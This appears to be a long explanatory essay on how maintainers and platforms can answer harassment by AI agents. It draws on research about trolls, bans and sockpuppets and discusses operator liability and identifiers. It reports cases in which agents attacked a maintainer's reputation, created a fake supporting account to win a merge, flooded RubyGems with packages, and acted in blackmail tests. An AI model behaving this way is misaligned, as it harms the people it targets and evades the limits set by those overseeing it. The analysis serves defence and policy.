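Some replies have reduced abuse, which counts against the advice never to reply. Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, studied white men on Twitter who had harassed others with a racist slur against black people. There were 231 of them, according to Quartz's *Racist tweeters can be convinced to stop spreading hate*. When one used the slur again, an account that Munger controlled reminded him that "there are real people who are hurt" by such language.

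Munger ran four such accounts. Two had white cartoon faces and two had black ones, and in each pair one account had 500 followers and the other had two. Only the white account with 500 followers generally reduced the use of the slur. Quartz reports that its 50 subjects used the word an estimated 186 fewer times over the next month, or nearly four fewer times each. VICE News' *Twitter bots can fight racism if they're white and popular* reports that one set of subjects used more slurs after hearing from the black account with two followers. All four accounts sent the same message, so the difference came from who seemed to be sending it.

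A larger experiment by Hangartner and colleagues (2021), described in *A Taxonomy of Response Strategies to Toxic Online Content* (2025), tested different replies on 1,350 English-speaking Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages. Some users got an appeal to empathy for the victims, some a warning about consequences, and some a joke, while a control group got no reply. Only the appeals to empathy consistently reduced hateful behaviour. *Perceiving and Countering Hate* (2024) reports that they also led users to delete more of their hateful posts and made a backlash less likely.

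Later research also favours calm replies. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* examined more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter over four years from 2015. Hate was lowest after people gave their opinion without insulting anybody, even if they offered no facts. Sarcasm sometimes helped, especially against organised extremist groups. This was not an experiment, so people may have chosen to reply calmly where the discussion was already calmer, though the researchers tried to compare similar cases. *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* reports that asking people to see things from a minority's point of view reduced both hate speech and its spread.

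Other replies may backfire. *A Taxonomy of Response Strategies* cites work by Schäfer and colleagues (2023) suggesting that encouraging bystanders to defend victims might lead to more abuse. *Echoes of Discord* (2025) notes that people who post hate may see a critical reply as an attempt to coerce them, and hold on to their views more firmly. It adds that few studies have looked at how abusers experience replies.

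In Munger's experiment, the reply came from a bystander. A reply from the target could work differently, because it shows the harasser that the attack had an effect. The researchers were also trying to reduce racist language, whereas a maintainer under attack has something specific the attacker wants. But none of the successful replies gave the abuser anything, so they support refusing courteously rather than harshly, and don't support making concessions.

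### When the harasser wants the target to go away

Many harassers want to silence their target, not to get attention as "don't feed the trolls" assumes. Geek Feminism quotes the blogger s.e. smith, who had received a long series of rape and death threats and told a friend that the people sending them "want you to shut up." Such threats often worked, and smith had watched other bloggers drop certain subjects or close their blogs.

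Ignoring a harasser is firm only if the target carries on with everything else. If the harasser wants the target to go silent, silence is a concession. A maintainer who stops reviewing code because of an attack has given the attacker something, even if he never replies.

smith did carry on, while keeping a file of threats and forwarding the worst to the police. One man had written from his work address at a progressive organisation, so smith sent his message to his supervisor. She thanked smith, who heard nothing more about it and saw the man on stage at a gala several months later. Exposing harassers evidently doesn't always shame them or get them into trouble.

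Ignoring works even less well against a group. Someone whose calls go unanswered fifty times may learn to stop, but if fifty people call once each, each of them learns almost nothing. If they coordinate, they can also reward each other with attention and don't need the target's. Silence also makes it harder for targets to find out that they share a harasser. The Geek Feminism post describes two friends of its author who took some time to discover that the same person was harassing them both, because neither had spoken about it publicly.

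Phillips, who studies trolling, objects in *Don't feed the trolls?* that the advice to ignore trolls blames the target, because it implies that the abuse would have stopped if the target had kept quiet. She still thinks most aggressors want an audience. She recommends deleting their comments without ceremony where possible, and sometimes calling them out in public. The essayist Film Crit Hulk, quoted in *Responding to trolls?*, says that ignored harassers usually push harder, as stalkers do, and would rather have moderators remove people who break the rules.

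That may be true of the harassers people write essays about. But people whose harassers lost interest after a week have less reason to write an essay, so personal accounts probably make ignoring harassers look less effective than it is. These accounts do show that ignoring harassers sometimes fails badly.

There is even less evidence on stalkers and other persistent harassers. De Becker advises cutting off contact completely, so that the harasser learns that nothing will get a reply. Film Crit Hulk warns that stalkers who feel ignored become more dangerous. Both could be right if some stalkers give up after a surge of harassment and others don't, but neither writer gives figures on which is more likely. A target who cuts off contact should therefore keep the messages and tell somebody about them, in case the harasser turns up in person.

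Reporting may not bring quick help. A commenter on the Geek Feminism post described a man known as Mabus, who had sent huge numbers of threatening messages to many people. At least two of them had documented the threats and filed formal police complaints. According to the commenter, the police acted only after receiving so many complaints in a short time that they felt a bit harassed themselves.

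### The case for not replying

Defenders of the advice to ignore trolls can say that replying is usually worse, even if silence doesn't always work. The Center for Countering Digital Hate argues that a public figure who answers trolls shows their message to people who would never have seen it, makes it look like one side of a respectable debate, and confirms that the abuse hurts. It quotes a white nationalist group's playbook, which recommends provoking public figures into complaining because the media attention is free.

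The guide also explains that an attack can seem to have a bigger audience than it does, because trolls mostly follow each other. If a hundred accounts with a thousand followers each attack someone, she may imagine an audience of 100,000 when the real one may be barely more than a thousand.

The guide also advises people to block the accounts, turn off notifications, save anything that might be criminal, report it and get help. This answers much of what Phillips and Film Crit Hulk say, since they also want abuse removed. They disagree with the guide mainly over whether the target should speak publicly about the attack. The guide advises against it, on the grounds that even a post about being targeted attracts more abuse.

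That advice suits a politician with a million followers better than it suits Shambaugh, because a politician's reply gives trolls an audience they lack. The agent's post about Shambaugh was already circulating without his help, and if he had stayed silent, more readers would have seen only the agent's side. The guide also warns that refuting a claim can entrench it, but *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, one of the papers it recommends on the subject, found that people mostly accept corrections.

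Publicity also gave Shambaugh a second false story to correct. An article about the case in the technology magazine Ars Technica attributed quotations to him that he had never written. He guessed that its writers had asked a chatbot to fetch quotations from his blog, which blocks AI programs, and that the chatbot had made some up. The magazine withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations.

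A reasonable compromise is to address the readers rather than the attacker. The target can post one factual account where the false one is spreading, and then stop. If hardly anybody has seen the attack, even that is probably unnecessary.

### How AI agents differ from human harassers

Researchers have much less evidence about AI agents. On 14 November 2026, nine months after the matplotlib case, Matias (2026), who studies online communities, asked whether anybody was collecting examples of agents used for harassment. He expected both deliberate and unintentional cases to become more common. Without such a collection, researchers can't tell how often agents harass people or which replies make them stop.

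| | Human harassers | AI agents | Does the research on people apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Enjoyment, anger, a cause, or driving someone away | Usually an assigned task, sometimes with instructions to seek attention or not to back down | Only where the motives match |
| Fatigue | They get tired or bored | They continue until the run ends or someone stops them | No |
| Shame | Some respond to criticism, depending on who it comes from | They can apologise, but it is unclear whether criticism restrains them | Untested |
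| Cost of a message | A few minutes | A little computing time | No |
| Tone of the reply | Insults make trolling more likely | Insults could have a similar effect | Untested |
| Audience | Many want one | An audience helps them put pressure on the target | Partly |

Attention seems to matter to some agents, but probably not because they enjoy it. For an agent like MJ Rathbun, which had scheduled reminders to answer comments, a reply is more a new task than a reward. Ignoring such an agent could work better than ignoring a human troll, because the agent would have nothing to answer. It might even stop immediately, rather than gradually as in extinction.

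Ignoring wouldn't have worked on the agent in July 2026, which was trying to get its code merged. When the maintainer didn't merge it, the agent invented a supporter. A human troll who gets no reply has failed, but an agent with a task may treat silence as an obstacle. A target's response should therefore depend on what the agent is seeking. Silence can deny it an argument, but a clear refusal and a block are more useful if it is seeking access or a merge.

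An agent's motive can also be hard to infer from what it writes. MJ Rathbun wrote like someone with a grievance, and the July agent complained that a warning about its code was unfair. A person who writes like that is usually angry, but an agent may do it because it has learned from human text how people protest, or because protesting might help it finish the task. Sympathy could then be irrelevant, although it would do no harm as long as the maintainer didn't change his decision.

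Time and effort limit human harassers more than agents. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a target has a 1% chance of giving in to each message, so that getting a concession takes 100 messages on average. If each message takes a person five minutes, that is more than eight hours of work, and most people would give up. If each message costs an agent's operator one cent, the average total is one dollar. Concessions too rare for most people to pursue could therefore still be worth pursuing with an agent.

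The evidence on cooling off doesn't apply well to AI agents either. CNN commenters were less likely to have a second comment flagged if they waited before posting again. But an agent that resumes from the same record reads the same words whether ten seconds or ten hours have passed. A pause helps only if something changes during it, for example if the agent's operator checks on it. Locking a discussion for an hour is still useful for the people in it.

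The research on tone may also apply to agents, since an insulting discussion could lead an agent to write insults even if it isn't in a bad mood. But the July agent was polite for much of its attack and was still dangerous. A civil tone therefore doesn't show that an agent has backed down, although with people it often does.

The results on empathy are harder to apply to AI agents. Appeals to empathy worked on Twitter users where warnings of consequences did not, but the limited evidence on agents suggests the opposite. In the blackmail experiments, the prospect of an audit restrained the models more reliably than a warning that employees would lose their jobs.

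Empathy may still work on agents. When Anthropic put a remark about harm to real people into Mythos 5's earlier reasoning, far fewer runs led to an attack. Where such a remark appears may matter more than what it says. A maintainer can only write in the discussion, where the agent reads his appeal as a message from someone in its way. Munger's subjects also cared who was speaking, though for different reasons.

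Hangartner and colleagues' experiment would be easy to repeat with agents. Researchers could give copies of the same agent the same refusal, followed by an appeal to empathy, a warning, a joke or nothing, and count how many copies went on to attack. The experiment would take days instead of months, and researchers could simulate the maintainer so that nobody had to endure the abuse.

An audience may affect agents differently from people. Demir's public warning gave the July agent another person to persuade instead of making it withdraw. The warning still reached the maintainer, who needed to hear it. A target can therefore judge a public reply by its effect on human readers and treat any effect on the agent as a bonus.

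Automatic replies could reduce the agent's advantage in effort. Munger's accounts show that a standard message can sometimes influence a person, and a project could send one to every agent whose request it refuses. The project should send the message only once. If the agent and the project's program both have instructions to answer every comment, they could keep replying to each other for hours, and a maintainer would have to clean up the discussion.

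The research on people still applies to the people around an agent. Readers who believe its accusations may start harassing the target, and they do get angry, tired and bored. The agent's operator may enjoy the fuss or be embarrassed by it. An agent that wants nothing from an argument can still start one among people who do, and a calm public reply is then mostly for those people.

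## Bans, new accounts and the person who runs the agent

After a maintainer refuses an agent's code, the agent can still post in the project. The maintainer can block its account, and the website that hosts the project can ban it. Researchers have studied how bans affect people ever since Reddit, Twitter and other large sites began shutting out users and whole communities in the 2010s.

### What bans did to people

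In 2015 Reddit closed several of its forums for harassment. The best known, with more than 150,000 subscribers, was for ridiculing fat people, and another was for racism against black people. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) followed about 25,600 accounts that had posted in these two forums. They matched each with another Reddit account of similar age, score and activity.

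After the closure, 21% of the accounts from the larger forum stopped posting, compared with 10% of the matched accounts. The accounts that remained active posted about as often as their matches, but their use of hateful words typical of the closed forums fell by 91% among those from the larger forum and 81% among those from the racist one. Users immediately set up replacement forums, but within weeks these had died out or Reddit had banned them. The existing forums that took in the displaced users did not become more hateful.

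The size of the drop depends on the list of words. The researchers had picked about twenty clearly hateful words for each forum by hand. With a longer, program-generated list, the drop for the racist forum was 59%, and neither list would catch slurs that people invented later. The researchers also couldn't tell whether someone whose account fell silent had left Reddit or opened another account.

Bans on famous people had large effects too. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deplatforming as a Moderation Strategy on Twitter* (Jhaver, Boylston and colleagues, 2021) covered the six months before and after Twitter removed three far-right figures, including the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones. Posts about them fell by 92% on average. Their supporters posted about 13% less, and a program rated the supporters' posts about 6% less toxic. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces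 Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) examined 165 removals of 101 influencers from various sites, using people who were banned later as the comparison. A year after a ban, Google searches for the banned person were 63% lower than they would otherwise have been, and views of their Wikipedia page were 43% lower. Temporary bans also reduced attention.

These influencers had followers to lose, and an agent usually doesn't. Twitter quickly banned any new account they opened under their real names, and under a false name they would have had no followers. An agent trying to get its code merged doesn't need any. MJ Rathbun got readers for its post by linking to it in matplotlib's own discussion, which any new account could have done. The results for ordinary Reddit users are a better guide, but even those users had lost a place where others applauded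 them, which may not matter to an agent.

### Where banned users went

Some communities moved to other websites. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, studied a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, which Reddit restricted, and one for "incels" (men who blame women for their lack of a partner), which Reddit banned. Both communities set up their own sites, and daily posts fell by 55% for the Trump forum and 73% for the incel forum. The Trump supporters whom the researchers could trace by username posted a little over half as much as before.

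The Trump forum also became more toxic. Among posts about the opponents it targeted most, the share that a program rated as highly toxic rose from roughly 2% to 3% right after the move, then began to decline slowly. The researchers found no clear change on the incel forum.

Closing a whole website may achieve less. Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, went offline for about six weeks in early 2021. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* analyzed the browsing of more than 112,000 people and found that similar networks, such as Gab and Rumble, prospered after Parler's removal.

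A project's ban keeps an agent out of its discussions but does little to protect a maintainer's good name. It also leaves the agent free to go to other projects, which matters to their maintainers even if the one who banned it only wanted it out of his own. MJ Rathbun went on offering code elsewhere after matplotlib turned it down, and a block by matplotlib would not have changed that. A block also would not have removed the hostile post, which was on the agent's own blog. The blog's address shows that it ran on GitHub's free web hosting, so GitHub could have taken the post down, but matplotlib could not.

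### How people come back under new names

People who evade bans are hard to study because the successful ones look like ordinary users. In *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022) got around this by using Wikipedia's records of people its moderators had caught running several accounts. They found 8,551 cases in which someone opened a new account after a ban and Wikipedia later banned the new account too.

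The typical evader came back after just under five days. The new account lasted three and a half days before the next ban, compared with 18 days for the old one, but in 32% of cases it outlasted the old one. These evaders swore less, chose less similar usernames and went on editing many of the same pages.

These figures leave out evaders Wikipedia never caught, so evasion probably works more often than they show. The researchers cite Reddit's statement that its moderators identify only 10% of evaders. The figures also leave out people who came back and behaved well, whom a maintainer would be glad to have.

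Some people run several accounts at the same time. Researchers call these accounts sockpuppets. In *An Army of Me*, Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues (2017) searched the comment sections of nine websites with a total of 2.9 million users. They counted accounts as belonging to one person if they repeatedly posted from the same internet address, in the same discussions, within 15 minutes of each other. Using this strict test, they found 3,656 sockpuppets in 1,623 groups, most of which had only two accounts. In 30% of pairs, one account supported the other, and in 10% it attacked the other.

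The agent in the July 2026 case, whose first account thanked its second, behaved much like the people in the 30%. Kumar and colleagues quote an exchange in which one account praised a blog, the other said thanks, and a bystander told the author to stop talking to himself. But people usually opened the second account before the first had written a fifth of its posts, which suggests they had planned it, while the July agent opened its second account when it met resistance.

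### When accounts open faster than anyone can close them

Suppose a moderator needs five minutes to check an account and ban it. A person who follows the Wikipedia pattern uses each account for about three and a half days and waits about five days before opening the next, so banning that person's accounts takes less than four hours a year. An agent that opens one account a minute creates 480 accounts while the moderator sleeps for eight hours, and banning them takes 40 hours. If new accounts arrive faster than 12 an hour, the moderator can never catch up by hand.

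A program could do the banning instead. Niverthi and colleagues trained one to recognise evaders from their first three edits. Given one evader and one ordinary newcomer, it rated the evader as more suspicious about 85% of the time. A program with that accuracy could catch about 80% of evaders while also flagging about 25% of ordinary newcomers. Their test data had 57 ordinary newcomers for every evader, and at that ratio 18 of every 19 flagged accounts would be innocent.

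Agents could make this worse. Programs that look for evaders and sockpuppets rely partly on writing style, since one person's accounts tend to sound alike. But agents that run on the same model may sound alike even if their operators are unconnected, and one operator can tell several agents to write in different styles.

A site that can neither ban accounts by hand nor sort them reliably can stop accepting new ones. RubyGems, where Ruby programmers publish and download packages of ready-made code, did this in May 2026. A member of its security team called the situation a "major malicious attack", The Hacker News reported. On 11 and 12 May, newly opened accounts uploaded more than 2,000 packages.

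Pingoru's *RubyGems Outage History* (2026) reproduces the site's own messages about the closure. RubyGems announced on the morning of 12 May that it had stopped new registrations. By early on 13 May it had blocked the accounts, and the flood had stopped. It reopened registration on 16 May, 92 hours after the announcement. Registration had stayed closed for about 74 hours after the flood ended, while staff arranged a firewall and tighter limits on opening accounts. People who already had accounts could publish and download as usual, so the closure affected only newcomers.

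Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems*, attributed the packages to agents that OpenAI was running internally. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and the agents sought the same sort of files, by the same methods, as agents that had taken over a German wiki that month. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, reports that OpenAI has confirmed the wiki agents were its own, and finds the resemblance between the two sets of agents the most convincing part of the case. The attribution is probably right. Anyone can put "oai" in a name, but the resemblance would be hard to fake because the flood of packages came months before Kitts and colleagues described the wiki agents in public.

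These agents seem to have been collecting public documents from British local councils. As far as anyone knows, they were not trying to change anybody's decision, so this was not pressure in the sense of the matplotlib case. This episode does show what denial can involve when agents arrive in large numbers. It also shows that a closure does little to deter them, because Kitts and colleagues found five more packages from the agents on 26 and 27 May and another 83 on 18 June. The tighter limits may have helped, since 83 is far fewer than 2,000, but the agents may also have had less reason to come.

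Other projects have restricted strangers for longer than four days. In 2026 GitHub began letting projects accept proposed changes (pull requests) only from people they already work with. That would have kept MJ Rathbun out of matplotlib, but also the beginner for whom Shambaugh had set the task aside. The same year curl, a program that a huge number of devices use to transfer data, ended its bug bounty, which had paid people for reporting security flaws. Its maintainers had been getting too many worthless reports, many written with AI. Anyone can still report a flaw, and there is no longer a reward for sending junk, but a student who finds a real flaw no longer gets paid.

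Some projects have written rules about AI instead. In 2024, Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned contributions made with AI tools. Matplotlib asks for a human who understands the change. These rules spare honest newcomers most of the trouble, but an agent can claim to be human, so they work best on operators who would rather follow the rules than lie.

### Why the operator is easier to deter

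Unlike an agent, an operator usually remembers what happened and has a legal identity, so a penalty could work on them as it does on other people. The operator can also switch the agent off.

The operators in the 2026 cases behaved differently. AISI quickly shut down its test runs, published a report and promised to change its methods, while MJ Rathbun's operator stayed anonymous and let the agent keep running. When Kitts and colleagues published, four months after the flood, OpenAI had not told RubyGems that its agents were responsible. Willison thinks the company either still couldn't find the episode in its own records or knew and said nothing. A penalty can make a company that knows about an incident more willing to report it, but a company that doesn't know needs a reason to look for it.

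The threat of paying compensation deters an operator only if the victim can find them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in a hundred unsupervised runs harms somebody, that the average harm is $10,000, and that supervising a run would prevent the harm and cost $40 of the operator's time. Each unsupervised run then causes an average of $100 of harm, which is more than the $40 cost of supervision, so operators ought to supervise.

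| Chance that the victim can identify the operator | Operator's average payment per unsupervised run | Cheaper choice for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 | Supervise |
| 50% | $50 | Supervise |
| 25% | $25 | Leave the agent alone |
| 2% | $2 | Leave the agent alone |

The two choices break even when the chance of identification is 40%. A court could make up for a lower chance by awarding more than the harm, but at 2% it would have to award $200,000 for $10,000 of harm, and many hobbyists could not pay that. Raising the chance of identification is more practical than raising the penalty.

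Liability can't deter operators who don't think about it or have never heard of the rules. In interviews, Nguyen and colleagues found that many people who build or run AI systems had never come across the standards meant to govern them.

### What the law can reach at present

A victim can't sue an agent, so they have to sue the operator, the company behind the model, or the makers of the software in between. Whether the claim succeeds depends largely on whether the victim must prove fault. An operator who gave an agent a harmless task can say, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, that they didn't write the attack or see it before the agent posted it.

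Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It would have done little for Shambaugh, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not damage to reputation. It also exempts free software that people develop outside any business, which probably includes much of the software hobbyists use to run agents. Nguyen and colleagues add that experts dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers open-source autonomous agents.

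Platforms have more freedom to act than victims do. Jhaver and colleagues note that US law protects websites when they remove users or content, so GitHub can ban an agent without proving anything in court. GitHub's terms of service have long allowed accounts that only a machine uses, as long as a human sets up the account, gives a working email address and accepts responsibility for what it does. Under those terms, every agent on GitHub should already have a responsible person. But an email address can be as easy to replace as a username, and a maintainer under attack can't see who the responsible person is.

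### Is there really no one to blame?

Nguyen and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that some arrangements of people, companies and software make accountability impossible. They wrote 20 questions to detect the conditions that cause this, and found 17 of the 20 conditions in OpenClaw, the software that ran MJ Rathbun. Hundreds of people had contributed to OpenClaw, and nobody had clear responsibility for it. Its licence disclaims all liability and can't be withdrawn, and there is no central switch to turn off every copy.

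They also point out that people could see only the agent, which had a human-sounding name and accounts on several sites. Earlier research on fake accounts mostly assumed that a human had designed the disguise, but here it came from OpenClaw's default settings, which include the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." for a new agent.

Nguyen and colleagues' description is accurate, but their conclusion goes further than their evidence. They worked from OpenClaw's documentation, Shambaugh's account and a security analysis, all public, and had no way to see what was in GitHub's sign-in records or the model companies' billing records. A court might have been able to get the operator's name from either. They list the absence of any legal action over the attack as a sign that the law can't reach such cases, but Shambaugh may just not have thought a lawsuit was worth his time.

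They do allow that changing the arrangement can make accountability possible. Where it can't, they suggest making some human liable regardless of fault, or restricting the use of such systems. Liability regardless of fault would spare victims from working out why an agent attacked them, which even the operator may not know. But MJ Rathbun's operator came forward voluntarily and released the agent's instructions, and an operator who expected a large bill would probably have deleted everything and kept quiet. Nguyen and colleagues themselves warn that relying on penalties can discourage people from engaging with accountability, and that rewards may work better. Reducing what operators owe if they report an incident promptly and keep their records might preserve some of that openness.

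The companies that supply the models are easier to find than hobbyists and can change the behaviour of every copy of a model at once. But MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several companies' models, so each company saw only part of what the agent did. One company's model may have researched Shambaugh and another's may have written the blog post. A company has no reason to refuse a request to look up a programmer's past work if that is all it sees, but it could still refuse to write an attack on a named private person, since that request looks bad by itself.

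Companies could compare records to piece together such a case, but that would mean sharing their customers' private work with competitors. An operator can also avoid these companies by running a freely available model on their own computer, where nobody else sees the requests and no company can cut the agent off. Making model companies liable would therefore mainly help victims of agents that use commercial models. It could also push some of the worst operators towards models that no company monitors.

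If only the model company, Anthropic, had been liable for the July incident, AISI would also have had less reason to run the tests carefully. Anthropic would have had less reason to fix the model if only AISI had been liable. Each party should probably answer for what it controlled, but a victim should not have to work out who controlled what before getting help.

### Labels that lead back to a person

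An agent identifier is a label that an agent shows to the people and websites it deals with. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) discusses such labels, along with activity logs and live monitoring. A label is useful against pressure only if someone ties it to the agent's operator.

The operator could prove who they are to a registrar, such as GitHub or an independent body. The registrar would issue a digital credential that others can check and can't forge. Each account the agent opens would show that it belongs to an agent and display a number that stands for the operator, not their name. A maintainer could send a complaint to that number or block it. The registrar would reveal the name only if a court ordered it to.

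A block would then apply to all of an operator's agents, no matter how many accounts the agents opened or what they remembered. The 480 accounts in the earlier example would all show the same number, so the moderator could remove them in five minutes. An operator who got complaints from four projects in a week would also find it hard to claim they hadn't known.

Labeling has a weakness, since an agent can leave the label off and pose as a person, as the July agent would have done. If only honest operators label their agents, the labels will mostly identify agents that maintainers have little reason to fear.

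But MJ Rathbun's operator seems to have been careless rather than determined to hide what the agent was, and careless operators tend to keep the default settings. If OpenClaw's defaults had instructed each new agent to state that it was an AI and give a contact for its operator, Shambaugh might have reached that person on the first day instead of hearing from them on the sixth. Changing a default is also much easier than passing a law, although any operator can override it.

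### What identification takes away

A site that wants to catch agents posing as people has to ask people to prove they aren't agents. Asking for a passport would work, but it would burden the human users. Niverthi and colleagues explain that Wikipedia doesn't require personal details because being identified could threaten some contributors' careers or even their safety. The same is true for some software developers, such as those who work on tools for getting around government censorship.

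Requiring contributors to identify themselves can also help an attacker. If they all had to publish their legal names, an agent that researched its target, as MJ Rathbun did, could find more information about that person. A registrar could keep the names private, but they would be exposed if someone stole its files.

| Rule | What it does about agents | What it asks of people |
|---|---|---|
| Agents must carry a label tied to an operator | Reaches honest and careless operators | Nothing, unless they run an agent |
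| New accounts without a label start with tight limits | Slows agents that pose as people | Patience from every newcomer |
| Everyone proves to a registrar that they are one person | Stops an operator from using hundreds of accounts | Trust in the registrar |
| Everyone publishes a legal name | Lets anyone find the operator, if the name is real | Their anonymity |

The first two rules are probably enough for most projects. They let people stay anonymous, and limiting newcomers to one open request at a time does little harm, because few beginners need two. An agent with a thousand unlabelled accounts could still open a thousand requests, so a project facing a flood of requests may need the third rule for a while.

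The third rule doesn't have to reveal anyone's identity if the registrar uses the signed identifiers that Friedman and Resnick proposed. A contributor could still lend their identifier to an agent. But if the site banned the agent for attacking a maintainer, the contributor would be shut out too, because they couldn't get a second identifier for that site.
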